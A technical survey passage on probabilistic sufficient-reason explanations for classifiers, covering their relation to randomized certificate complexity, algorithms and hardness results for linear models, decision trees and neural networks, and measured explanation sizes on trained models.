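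In these models, any exceptions that a free feature causes are not rare. Decision trees with short paths have a weaker version of this property. Suppose every path in a tree tests at most h binary features, and some completion of the fixed features gets a different class from x. That completion reaches its leaf through at most h tests of free features. A random completion agrees with it on those features with probability at least 2^−h, and if it does, it reaches the same leaf. So if there are any exceptions, they make up at least 2^−h of the completions.

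In a tree of depth h, any set with a probability above 1 − 2^−h is therefore a sufficient reason. For depth 5, the threshold is 31/32, or about 0.97. At δ = 0.999999, no tree of depth 19 or less has a gap. A large gap at high confidence requires a model that can combine many features in a single decision, as a weighted sum does.

### Random checks in place of random inputs

Complexity theorists have studied another way to relax a guarantee, which allows only a limited reduction in size. Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* defines the randomized certificate complexity of a function at x. A verifier is given x as the claimed input and reads randomly chosen features of the actual input y to check that y is in the same class. It must always accept if y = x and must reject every y from the other class with probability at least 1/2. The complexity at x is the smallest expected number of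 features such a verifier has to read.

Here the features are chosen at random, and the check has to work for every input. With a δ-sufficient reason, the features are fixed and the input is random.

In the 1,000-feature model with one heavy feature, a verifier for the all-ones instance can read feature 1 and one light feature picked at random. Any input in class 0 has either feature 1 at 0 or at least 750 of the 999 light features at 0, so the verifier detects it with probability at least 3/4. These two features are enough even if an adversary sets all the light features to 0, which makes the one-feature explanation wrong.

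The two relaxations can also require very different numbers of features. In an example from Aaronson, the output is 1 if at least √n of n features are 1, and x is the instance with every feature at 0. With n = 10,000 the threshold is 100, so an explanation that always holds must fix 9,901 zeros. A verifier needs to read only 69 random features, because if an input has 100 or more ones, the sample includes at least one of them with probability above 1/2. But if an explanation fixes only a few zeros and the other features are filled in at random, the input has about 5,000 ones and is in the wrong class. Even an explanation that only has to hold with probability δ = 0.99 can leave just 168 or so features free, so it must fix about 9,832.

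| Model and instance | Guarantee | δ = 0.99 | Random check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One heavy feature, d = 1,000, all ones | 251 | 1 | at most 2 |
| Copy of feature 1 with d − 1 exceptions, d = 1,000, all ones | 1,000 | 1 | 500 |
| At least 100 of 10,000 features, all zeros | 9,901 | about 9,832 | at most 69 |
| Parity, d = 1,000, any instance | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

The figures of 500 come from sensitivity. If flipping one feature changes the class, the verifier must read that feature with probability at least 1/2, or it will accept the flipped input too often. With 1,000 such features, it must read at least 500 on average, and reading a random half of the features is enough.

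At a single instance, the random check can be shorter than the guarantee by any factor, as the first row suggests for larger d. The difference is limited if we compare the worst instance for each measure. If the random check needs at most r features at every instance, then no instance needs more than 4r² features for a guarantee. The proof adapts an argument by Nisan that Aaronson describes. It uses blocks, where a block is a set of features such that flipping all of them changes the class but flipping only some of them does not.

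1. At x, collect blocks that share no features until no more can be added. Fixing all the features in these blocks guarantees the class, because any exception would contain another block that could have been added.
2. The verifier for x must read something from each block with probability at least 1/2. Otherwise it would too often accept the input in which that block is flipped. There are therefore at most 2r blocks.
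3. Flip one whole block. In the resulting instance, flipping any one of its features back changes the class again. The verifier for that instance must read each of these features with probability at least 1/2, so the block has at most 2r features.

This gives at most 2r × 2r features in total. Gilmer and colleagues showed that the quadratic gap is attainable, using fractional certificates. These give each feature a weight between 0 and 1 instead of including or excluding it, and their size matches the randomized measure up to a constant factor. *Quadratically Tight Relations for Randomized Query Complexity* (2017) describes the building block of a function that attains the gap. At instances of class 0, the building block's fractional certificates have constant size while its ordinary ones grow in proportion to n, but at instances of class 1 both kinds need n features. The quadratic limit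 therefore applies only when the worst case is taken over both classes.

*Randomized query complexity can beat certificate complexity* (Ben-David and Kothari, 2026) settled a long-standing open question by constructing a function for which a quadratic saving is possible even without knowing x in advance. A randomized algorithm can find the class of any input, with high probability, by reading roughly the square root of the number of features needed for a guarantee. The input records the results of races between athletes from 2n countries, and the output is 1 if there is a champion. A champion must finish first in at least half of their races, so the algorithm can find a short list of candidates by looking up a few winners for each country. It reads on the order of n log n bits, whereas proving that there is no champion can take on the order of n² bits.

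No quadratic limit holds for δ-sufficient reasons, because the second step of the proof fails for them. A verifier has to check every block, since the input may be the one with that block flipped. A δ-sufficient reason can leave out a block if flipping it produces an exception that random completions rarely reach. In the function that copies feature 1 with d − 1 exceptions, each feature is its own block at the all-ones instance, and the one-feature explanation leaves out all but one of them, a saving that comes entirely from averaging over inputs.

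## How are the smallest explanations found, and at what cost?

Finding the smallest δ-sufficient reason requires choosing which of the 2^d possible sets of features to fix, and computing the probability that a random completion of that set keeps the class. For linear models, choosing the set is easy but computing the exact probability is hard. The reverse is true for decision trees, and both tasks are hard for neural networks.

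### Sorting the features of a linear model

A set of features guarantees a linear model's decision if the positive scores outside it add up to no more than the margin. Fixing the features with the highest scores first gives the smallest such set, so an algorithm can sort the features by score, fix them one by one from the top, and stop as soon as the remaining positive scores total no more than the margin. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses an ordering of this kind to show that a minimum sufficient reason for a linear model can be found in polynomial time, which grows at most as a fixed power of the input's size.

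Under the uniform distribution, the same order is also best for every δ below 1. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove this with an exchange argument. Suppose an instance in class 1 has margin m, and a set S includes feature i but not feature j, even though j's score is at least as high. They swap the two features, so that j is fixed and i is free.

1. The swap doesn't affect the other free features. Let R be the total amount by which their random flips lower the weighted sum.
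2. Before the swap, j is free. Half the time it keeps its value, and the completion stays in class 1 if R ≤ m. Half the time it flips and lowers the sum by a further s_j. The probability of keeping the class is therefore

$$\tfrac12\Pr[R \le m] + \tfrac12\Pr[R \le m - s_j].$$

3. After the swap, the same formula holds with s_i in place of s_j. Because s_i ≤ s_j, the second term is at least as large as before, so the swap cannot lower the probability.

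Repeated swaps turn any set of k features into the k features with the highest scores, so no other set of that size can have a higher probability.

The probability also never falls as we move down the sorted list. Fixing a feature with a positive score keeps the half of the completions in which it has not flipped, and those have the higher sums. Once every feature with a positive score is fixed, the probability is 1. The smallest δ-sufficient reason is therefore the shortest run of features from the top of the list for which the probability reaches δ. Raising δ can only lengthen this run, so a minimum explanation for 0.99 contains one for 0.9.

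The argument requires i and j to be equally likely to flip. The result can fail if every feature is instead 1 with the same probability p, although Subercaseaux and colleagues remark that it still holds in that case. With weights (1, −2), a threshold of 1, the instance (1, 0) and p = 0.01, the scores are 1 and 2, so sorting selects feature 2. Fixing feature 2 gives class 1 with probability 0.01, because feature 1 then has to be 1 by chance. Fixing feature 1 instead gives class 1 with probability 0.99, because feature 2 is 0 with that probability.

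### Exact probabilities and the knapsack problem

Suppose we have n objects of various sizes and a knapsack that can hold a total size of up to T. Counting the selections of objects that fit is #P-complete, so a fast way to do it would give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

A linear model can encode this problem. Its weights are the sizes, the instance has every feature at 1, and the threshold is the total size minus T, so the margin is T. With no features fixed, a random completion flips a random selection of features, and it keeps the class if the flipped weights add up to at most T. The probability of keeping the class is therefore the number of selections that fit, divided by 2^n. Subercaseaux and colleagues use this correspondence but set the threshold at T + 1, which generally gives the wrong count.

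Finding the size of the smallest explanation is just as hard. At δ = c/2^n, that size is 0 exactly when at least c selections fit, so computing it for about n values of c is enough to find the count. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the minimum size for every linear model and every δ unless every counting problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time (FP = #P).

The difficulty arises only when the weights are large and δ is specified to very many digits. When the weights are small whole numbers, an algorithm can go through the features one at a time and keep a table of how many completions reach each possible sum. The 1,000-feature model with one heavy feature has only 2,000 possible sums, so its exact probabilities are easy to compute.

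### Searching the sorted list by sampling

For other linear models, one can estimate the probabilities by sampling. The algorithm of Subercaseaux and colleagues takes a target δ, a tolerance ε and a number γ that controls the risk of failure. It has four steps:

1. Draw a threshold δ* uniformly at random between δ − ε and δ + ε.
2. Compute the scores and sort the features.
3. Run a binary search for the shortest sufficient stretch of the list. At each step, fix the top k features, where k is halfway between the current limits, and draw M random completions. If the share that keeps the class is at least δ*, continue with smaller k, and otherwise with larger k.
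4. Return δ* and the set at which the search ends.

The random threshold makes it unlikely that the search has to settle a comparison too close for sampling. Consider a model with 100 light features of weight 1, one heavy feature of weight 1,000 and a threshold of 100. In the instance, the light features are 1 and the heavy one is 0. A completion is in class 1 if the heavy feature is 1 or all the light ones are, so fixing k light features gives class 1 with probability

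$$\tfrac12 + 2^{-(101-k)}.$$

At δ = 0.5, no features need to be fixed. But with 50 light features fixed, the probability exceeds 0.5 by only 2^−51, a difference too small for any feasible sample to detect. The sampled estimate falls below 0.5 about half the time. When it does, the search wrongly rules out every set of 50 or fewer.

If δ* is instead drawn from between 0.4 and 0.6, it is very unlikely to be that close to 0.5, so the algorithm almost certainly finds the right answer for the δ* it has drawn. That answer contains no features if δ* is below 0.5, and nearly always more than 90 if it is above.

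In general, the algorithm estimates each probability to within εγ/log₂ d. For any k, the chance that δ* falls that close to the true probability is at most γ/log₂ d, because δ* is drawn from an interval of width 2ε. Subercaseaux and colleagues add up the risks over about log₂ d steps and conclude that the search succeeds with probability at least 1 − 3γ. In very large models, neighboring probabilities can differ by less than the sampling error, so the search may return a set that is minimum for a threshold slightly different from δ*.

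The number of random completions per step is

$$M = \frac{(\log_2 d)^2}{2\varepsilon^2\gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{2\log_2 d}{\gamma}.$$

Each completion takes time proportional to d, so the running time is proportional to d/(ε²γ²), apart from logarithmic factors. For d = 500, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, M is about 3 × 10^8. Nine steps then require about 2.7 billion completions, or more than a trillion feature values, for a 97% chance of success. Subercaseaux and colleagues acknowledge that these settings already require a lot of computation.

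The search takes far less computation if the user accepts a set that is no larger than the smallest δ-sufficient reason but whose probability may be as low as δ − ε. Estimating each probability to within ε/2 and comparing the estimate with δ − ε/2 is then enough. With estimates this accurate, every stretch of the list whose probability is at least δ passes the test, and every stretch that passes has a probability of at least δ − ε. With d = 500 and ε = 0.1, about 1,500 completions per step give a 99% chance of success, without a random threshold.

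At δ = 0.999999, the tolerance has to be below one in a million, so the formula for M gives more than 10^18 completions per step. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires far more samples than necessary when failures are rare. If a set failed more than once in a million completions, 4.6 million random completions would include a failure with probability 99%. Finding no failures in that many completions is therefore good evidence that the set is a 0.999999-sufficient reason.

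### Why deleting features one at a time can fail

In a decision tree, a feature may count toward a class in one branch and against it in another, so the features have no single ranking. A simple method still finds a subset-minimal guaranteed explanation. It starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time, keeping each change that preserves the guarantee, until no single feature can be freed. Arenas and colleagues note that checking the guarantee takes only linear time for a tree.

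When δ is below 1, this method can fail, as it does for the instance (1, 1, 1) on the three-feature tree from Arenas and colleagues. The tree outputs 1 unless exactly two features are 1.

| Features fixed at 1 | Completions in class 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 of 8 | 5/8 |
| any one | 2 of 4 | 1/2 |
| any two | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 of 1 | 1 |

At δ = 5/8, the method stops immediately and returns all three features, although the empty set is enough. Fixing the first feature at its true value lowers the probability because it raises the share of inputs with exactly two 1s from three in eight to two in four.

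Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason for every decision tree and every δ. (P = NP would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, which most researchers doubt.) For decision trees, then, allowing exceptions makes subset-minimal explanations harder to find.

The problem is tractable for some types of tree. A polynomial-time algorithm can find subset-minimal explanations for monotone trees, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never moves an input from class 1 to class 0. If every subtree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree, a polynomial-time algorithm can find minimum explanations.

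### Settling for locally minimal explanations

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, propose finding a locally minimal set, one that no longer meets the threshold if any single feature is freed. Checking this for a set of k features takes k probability estimates, whereas checking subset-minimality can require checking all 2^k subsets. They estimate the probabilities by sampling or by approximate model counting, which encodes the classifier as a logical formula and estimates how many inputs satisfy it. They cite earlier experiments on decision trees in which 99.8% of locally minimal explanations were also subset-minimal.

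The order in which an algorithm frees features affects the size of the explanation. In an example from Izza and colleagues, a tree has three features and the target probability is 0.7. Feature 3 alone reaches 0.7, and features 1 and 2 together reach 0.75, but neither 1 nor 2 is enough alone. An algorithm that frees feature 3 first must therefore keep both of the others. To avoid this, they use sampling to estimate which features matter least and try to free those first.

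Their algorithm tests each feature only once, which does not always produce a locally minimal set. Take a linear model with weights (1, −1), a threshold of 0, the instance (1, 1) and δ = 0.7:

1. Freeing feature 1 lowers the probability to 1/2, so the algorithm keeps it fixed.
2. Freeing feature 2 leaves the probability at 1, so the algorithm frees it.
3. With feature 2 free, freeing feature 1 as well would give a probability of 3/4, which is enough. But the algorithm has already tested feature 1 and does not return to it.

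Repeating the pass until nothing changes solves this problem, and it takes at most d + 1 passes.

For linear models, a locally minimal explanation is always subset-minimal. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove this for every product distribution, not just the uniform one. It follows from what the sign of a score means:

1. A locally minimal set S contains no feature with a zero or negative score, because freeing such a feature never lowers the probability.
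2. Any smaller set S′ inside S lacks some feature j of S. Adding features to S′ until only j is missing never lowers the probability, because all their scores are positive.
3. S without j falls short of δ, since S is locally minimal. So S′ falls short as well.

The resulting set may not be of minimum size. But under the uniform distribution, freeing features from the lowest score upward gives a minimum set, because this order is the reverse of the sorted list. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can find minimum sets under other product distributions.

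### Choosing features for a neural network

Barceló and colleagues show that, for a neural network, deciding whether a single set guarantees the class is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Finding a minimum guaranteed set is harder, because it is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems about whether some choice works against every possible response. Here the choice is the set, and the responses are its completions.

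Checking an explanation that holds with high probability requires counting inputs. Wäldchen and colleagues show that, for Boolean circuits, deciding whether a δ-sufficient reason of a given size exists is complete for the class NP^PP, for any δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1. NP refers to choosing the set, and PP refers to comparing a count with a threshold. Boolean circuits are networks of AND, OR and NOT operations, which a neural network can reproduce.

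Sampling removes most of the difficulty of counting. If we only need to distinguish sets that reach δ from sets that fall below δ − 0.1, then testing 220 random completions gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3, and repeating the test makes errors as rare as we like.

But choosing the features remains hard. Wäldchen and colleagues show why by turning the choice into SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true.

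1. Replace each variable of the formula with an AND of q new features, and take the instance in which every feature is 1.
2. Fixing all q features of a group makes its variable true. Leaving them free makes it false with probability 1 − 2^−q. Choosing which groups to fix therefore amounts to choosing a truth assignment.
3. Let the model also output 1 if all of a large number of additional features are 1. If the formula has a solution, fixing the right groups is nearly always enough for class 1. If it has none, the only way to secure class 1 is to fix nearly all of the additional features.

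For a formula with 100 variables and δ = 0.99, groups of 14 features are enough. Even a rough estimate of the minimum size would therefore show whether the formula has a solution. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum size to within a factor of d^{1−α}, for any α > 0. Returning all d features is always within a factor of d of the minimum, so the theorem rules out any substantial improvement on that. Blanc and colleagues point out that guaranteed explanations of circuits are also hard to approximate, so the difficulty does not come from allowing exceptions.

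### Choosing features for a decision tree

In a decision tree, adding up the shares of completions that reach each leaf gives the exact probability quickly. Even so, Barceló and colleagues show that finding a minimum guaranteed explanation is NP-hard. Arenas and colleagues extend this hardness result to every fixed δ between 0 and 1.

Approximation fails here too, as Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, shows. For any ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish between these two situations in all trees, unless SAT has a fairly fast algorithm:

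- some set of at most d^ε features secures the class with probability at least 1 − ε
- every set that secures it with probability at least ε has at least d − d^ε features.

The SAT construction for circuits doesn't work for trees, because it is easy to tell whether a tree ever outputs 1. Kozachinskiy starts from a puzzle in which exactly one variable in each group has to be true. Part of a small tree picks a group at random and tests it. If the puzzle has a solution, the right choice of fixed features makes this tree output 1 with probability 7/8. If at most half the groups can be satisfied at once, every choice gives a slightly lower probability. To widen this difference, Kozachinskiy chains many copies of the tree into a larger one that outputs 1 if enough of the copies do. The combined tree is somewhat larger than polynomial in the size of the puzzle, so the theorem needs a stronger assumption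 than P ≠ NP.

### One set of features for all inputs

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, compare these explanations of single decisions with global ones, which use the same set of features for every input. They take a random input, keep its values for those features, draw the other values at random, and consider how often the new input gets the same class as the original. Adding features to the set never lowers this average, though it can lower the probability for a single input.

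In the three-feature tree, fixing one feature lowers the probability at (1, 1, 1) from 5/8 to 1/2 but raises the average over all inputs from 17/32 to 18/32. If p is the probability of class 1 given the fixed values, two random completions agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another feature splits p into two values whose mean is p. Because p² + (1 − p)² is convex, its average can only rise or stay the same.

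Deleting features one at a time therefore works for global explanations, and it takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. Bassan and colleagues show that it also takes polynomial time for neural networks and for tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many trees, when the completions come from a fixed dataset. For a single decision of such a model, unless P = NP, finding even a subset-minimal explanation is intractable, and the size of the smallest one cannot be efficiently approximated within any bounded factor, even if the dataset contains only one input.

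### What the hardness results assume

The table lists the main results for explaining a single decision. A "no" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists if the assumption in the next column is true.

| Model | Explanation sought | Polynomial time? | Assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | guaranteed, minimum | yes | none | Barceló and colleagues |
| Linear | δ < 1, minimum | no | FP ≠ #P | Subercaseaux and colleagues |
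| Linear | minimum for a threshold within ε of δ | yes, with sampling | none | Subercaseaux and colleagues |
| Decision tree | guaranteed, subset-minimal | yes | none | Arenas and colleagues |
| Decision tree | guaranteed, minimum | no | P ≠ NP | Barceló and colleagues |
| Decision tree | δ < 1, minimum or subset-minimal | no | P ≠ NP | Arenas and colleagues |
| Decision tree | δ < 1, within a factor of d^{1−α} of minimum | no | SAT takes more than quasi-polynomial time | Kozachinskiy |
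| Neural network | guaranteed, minimum | no | P ≠ NP | Barceló and colleagues |
| Neural network | δ < 1, within a factor of d^{1−α} of minimum | no | P ≠ NP | Wäldchen and colleagues |
| Neural network or tree ensemble | δ < 1, subset-minimal, completions from a dataset | no | P ≠ NP | Bassan and colleagues |

In October 2026, an AI system from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) describes in "The Exponential Time Refutation". The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, takes exponential time in the number of variables. P versus NP is still open, so the refutation does not affect the results that assume P ≠ NP, or the one that assumes FP ≠ #P, which follows from P ≠ NP.

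The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis affects Kozachinskiy's theorem more, because the theorem assumes that SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm, meaning one with a running time such as n^{log n}. The hypothesis implied this assumption, so refuting it removes an important argument for the assumption. However, an algorithm that runs in time 2^{o(n)} is enough to refute the hypothesis, and that is the bound in the title of Anthropic's separate refutation, "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026). A running time of 2^{√n} would meet that bound and still grow much faster than n^{log n}, so the refutation does not by itself contradict Kozachinskiy's assumption.

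### Succeeding on most inputs

These hardness results concern algorithms that must work for every model and every instance. Blanc and colleagues allow their algorithm to fail on a small share of inputs. They also compare the size of its explanations with the average size of the smallest guaranteed explanations over all inputs, rather than the minimum for the given instance. With these two relaxations, the algorithm runs in polynomial time for any model for which this average is small, and it needs only query access to the model.

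The first concession matters because, in the hardness proofs for circuits and trees, the difficulty lies in a single instance, the one with every feature at 1. In the circuit built from a SAT formula, a random input almost always makes every variable of the formula false. The circuit therefore gives nearly all inputs the same class, and for most of them the empty set is a good enough explanation. An algorithm can do well on this circuit without solving the formula if it is allowed to fail on the all-ones instance.

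The algorithm builds an explanation by repeatedly fixing the feature that does most to stabilize the model. Its measure is noise sensitivity, the probability that the output changes when each feature of a random input is redrawn with some small probability p. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. For each free feature, estimate by sampling how much fixing it would reduce the noise sensitivity, averaged over its two possible values.
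2. Select the feature with the largest reduction and fix it at its value in x.
3. Continue with the restricted model until the set reaches a preset size. Then use random completions to check that the class is stable enough, and report failure if it is not.

Blanc and colleagues contrast this with the search used for anchors, which adds whichever feature most increases the estimated probability of keeping the class. Suppose the model outputs the parity of two of its d features. Fixing any one feature leaves the probability at 1/2, so this measure doesn't distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones, and the search may add all d − 2 irrelevant features first. Noise sensitivity does distinguish them, because at p = 0.1 fixing either relevant feature lowers it from 0.095 to 0.05, while fixing an irrelevant feature has no effect.

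The choices for different inputs form the branches of a single decision tree, but the algorithm builds only the branch that x follows. To prove the guarantee, Blanc and colleagues use a theorem by Smyth to show that a model with small certificates on average is close to a shallow decision tree. If a tree agrees with the model on nearly all inputs, then for most inputs, the features tested along the input's branch nearly always determine the class.

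The bound on the size of the explanation does not depend on d, but it is far too large to be useful in practice. If C is the average size of the smallest guaranteed explanations and ε is the permitted error, the steps of the proof give a bound that grows like C⁶/ε³⁰, and requiring a low failure rate increases it further. At ε = 0.1, the factor 1/ε³⁰ alone is 10³⁰, which is more features than any model has.

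The bound also depends on guaranteed explanations, although the algorithm looks for probabilistic ones. In the 1,000-feature model with one heavy feature, C is about 126, even though a single feature is nearly always enough. The proof uses C only to bound the depth of a decision tree that approximates the model. For this model, a tree that tests only feature 1 is accurate on all but about 2 in 10^59 inputs, so using its depth instead of C gives a much smaller bound.

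## How much shorter are high-confidence explanations on trained models?

Allowing exceptions shortens explanations far less on trained models than on the 1,000-feature model with one heavy feature. Several groups have measured the lengths of guaranteed and high-confidence explanations on the same models and inputs, at thresholds between δ = 0.90 and 0.99. In most of their results, the average guaranteed explanation is one to three times as long as the average high-confidence one. The largest reduction is from 21.5 features to 2.9.

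### Naive Bayes classifiers

A naive Bayes classifier learns how common each feature value is within each class and treats the features as independent once the class is known. The logarithm of the odds between two classes is then a sum with one term per feature, so the classifier is a linear model, except that a feature can have more than two values.

In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza and colleagues trained these classifiers on ten public datasets and explained up to 200 test inputs from each. They started from a guaranteed explanation built by fixing the most influential features first, which gives the smallest possible one for a linear model. They then went through its features from least to most influential, freeing each one if the probability of the predicted class stayed at or above δ. They calculated these probabilities by counting completions, treating every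 combination of feature values as equally likely.

The average lengths depend on the target length as well as on the threshold δ. Izza and colleagues set a target of nine, seven or four features, and shortened an explanation only if it exceeded the target. On the mushroom dataset "agaricus", the average at δ = 0.95 falls from 10.3 features to 6.9 with a target of nine, and to 4.8 with a target of four. The average stays higher with a target of nine because guaranteed explanations of up to nine features are not shortened. On "adult", which uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, a target of nine changes almost nothing, while a target of four lowers the average at δ = 0.95 from 6.8 to 3.9.

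The target of four therefore gives the best measure of how much a lower threshold shortens explanations. The table shows their average sizes for seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Guaranteed | δ = 0.98 | δ = 0.90 | Reduction factor at δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agaricus | 22 | 10.3 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 36 | 12.2 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| adult | 12 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
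| mamo | 13 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| vote | 16 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| threeOf9 | 9 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| xd6 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.0 |

Izza and colleagues list one more feature for each dataset, such as 13 for adult and 23 for agaricus, apparently because they count the class label. They list ten features for xd6 in this table but nine in another. Of the other three datasets, "mushroom" and "chess" are versions of agaricus and kr-vs-kp and give similar results. On "tumor", the average explanation shrinks from 5.3 to 3.0 features at δ = 0.90.

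The reduction in length varies widely between inputs. On chess, with a target of seven features and δ = 0.98, the high-confidence explanations average 5.9 features with a standard deviation of 4.9, and 36% have more than seven. These figures would be roughly consistent with about two thirds of the explanations having two or three features and the rest having about twelve. The guaranteed explanations average 12.1 features, so the high-confidence ones are probably about a fifth as long for many inputs and hardly any shorter for many others.

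### Decision trees and decision diagrams

For decision trees, Izza and colleagues used a constraint solver to find minimum explanations both with and without a guarantee. They trained trees with a maximum depth of 16 and explained up to 500 inputs from each dataset, again under the uniform distribution.

| Dataset | Guaranteed | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| spambase | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
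| kr-vs-kp | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| adult | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| texture | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| dermatology | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| letter | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| soybean | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 |

Explanations shrink by a factor of two or more only on spambase, a junk email detection task with 57 features. The small effect elsewhere is not surprising, because exceptions in a tree are rare enough to ignore only if reaching them takes several tests on features that the explanation leaves free.

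The number of classes also seems to matter. The three datasets with only two classes, spambase, kr-vs-kp and adult, have the three largest reductions at δ = 0.90. With two classes, a random completion often lands in the right one. With 26 classes, as in the letter dataset, an explanation has to exclude nearly all the alternatives to reach 0.90, and by then it may be close to excluding all of them.

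Izza and colleagues also ran the anchors search on the same trees. With uniform sampling and its default target of 0.95, it returned explanations averaging 28 features on spambase, where an average of 3.7 is enough. So a general-purpose search can fail to find a short high-confidence explanation even when one exists.

The third set of models are decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can merge again. The six datasets have between six and nine features. Lowering δ to 0.95 has almost no effect on explanation size. On "lending", the average minimum size falls from 8.0 to 7.8, and then to 7.2 at δ = 0.90.

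With so few features, exceptions are rarely a small enough share of the completions to be allowed. In the tic-tac-toe dataset, each feature is a square that can hold a cross, a nought or nothing. If two of the nine squares are free, there are only nine completions, and a single exception lowers the probability to 8/9, which is below 0.90. An explanation must therefore leave at least three squares free to benefit from the relaxation. The guaranteed explanations fix 7.7 squares on average, and those for δ = 0.90 fix 7.3. The "corral" dataset, which has six features, shows the same effect. Its explanations have three features at δ = 0.95 and two at δ = 0.90. The two-feature explanations have a probability of 93.8%, which matches one exception among 16 completions.

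Arenas and colleagues measured true minimum explanation sizes with a SAT solver, a program that searches for a solution to a logical formula. Their trees classify rectangles in 5 × 5-pixel images as tall or wide. Each figure is an average over just three images.

| Leaves in the tree | Guaranteed | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 | δ = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 30 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 0 |
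| 40 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 2.7 |

For the two smaller trees, the explanation at δ = 0.60 is empty, because a random image is already in the right class at least 60% of the time.

Arenas and colleagues also explained trees that recognize the digit 1 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, but they computed only explanations that are guaranteed to hold. For images of other digits, these explanations averaged between 3 and 7 pixels, which leaves little room to shorten them. For images of a 1, the average rose from 17 pixels in a tree with 100 leaves to 44 in a tree with 500, while the tree's accuracy rose only from 98.8% to 99.3%. These longer explanations leave more room for a large reduction, but the logical formula for δ below 1 is much larger than the one for a guarantee, so they tested it only on the small images. Even there, computing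 an explanation for the 50-leaf tree took 33 seconds at δ = 0.95, compared with 0.04 seconds with a guarantee.

### A learned distribution instead of a uniform one

In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) drew the free features from a distribution learned from the data, so a random completion tends to resemble a real input. Their classifiers were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees.

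To find minimum guaranteed explanations, they searched through all the possibilities by brute force, which was feasible only after they had removed three features from adult and kept eleven. The guaranteed explanations averaged 4.30 features. For the high-confidence ones, they set the number of features in advance and looked for the set that made the model's average output most favorable to the class:

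| Number of features | Average probability of the same class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.99 |

By this measure, the reduction at 0.95 is a little more than twofold. But 0.95 is an average over inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so for some inputs two features give a probability below 0.95. Requiring every explanation to reach 0.95 could raise the average size. However, the search maximized the model's average output rather than the probability itself, so it may have missed better sets. Anchors did about as well on this dataset, with an average of 2.02 features and a probability of 0.98.

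Wang and colleagues expected the gap to widen with more features or more complex models. They also tested their method on an MNIST model that tells 3s from 5s, and found that ten pixels gave the same class with an average probability of 0.99. But they did not compute guaranteed explanations for that model, so the experiment gives no reduction factor.

### Random forests and binarized networks

The largest reductions come from *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, in which Izza and colleagues tested two kinds of larger model. The first is the random forest, a collection of decision trees that decide by majority vote. The researchers trained a forest on each of 17 datasets. They started from a subset-minimal guaranteed explanation and freed features while the estimated probability under uniform sampling stayed above 0.95. The table shows eight of the forests.

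| Dataset | Features | Classes | Guaranteed | δ = 0.95 | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ionosphere | 34 | 2 | 21.5 | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| german | 21 | 2 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| agaricus | 22 | 2 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| twonorm | 20 | 2 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| soybean | 35 | 18 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| adult | 12 | 2 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| lending | 9 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| parity5+5 | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 1.1 |

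The median reduction factor over all 17 forests is about 1.75. Apart from soybean, the high-confidence explanations average between 1.7 and 6.4 features, while the guaranteed ones average between 2.2 and 21.5. Most of the variation in the factor therefore comes from the length of the guaranteed explanations. The parity5+5 forest, which learns the parity of five of its ten features, has the smallest reduction. This fits the theory, since for an exact parity function the two kinds of explanation have the same length for any δ above 1/2.

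The second kind is the binarized neural network, in which weights and signals between neurons can only be −1 or +1. Izza and colleagues trained seven of them, each to distinguish two MNIST digits, and used δ = 0.99. Depending on the network, guaranteed explanations averaged 19 to 30 pixels and high-confidence ones 9 to 13. The guaranteed explanations were between 1.6 times (2 versus 6) and 2.9 times (0 versus 8) as long as the high-confidence ones, although 11 of the 100 searches for 0 versus 8 ran out of time.

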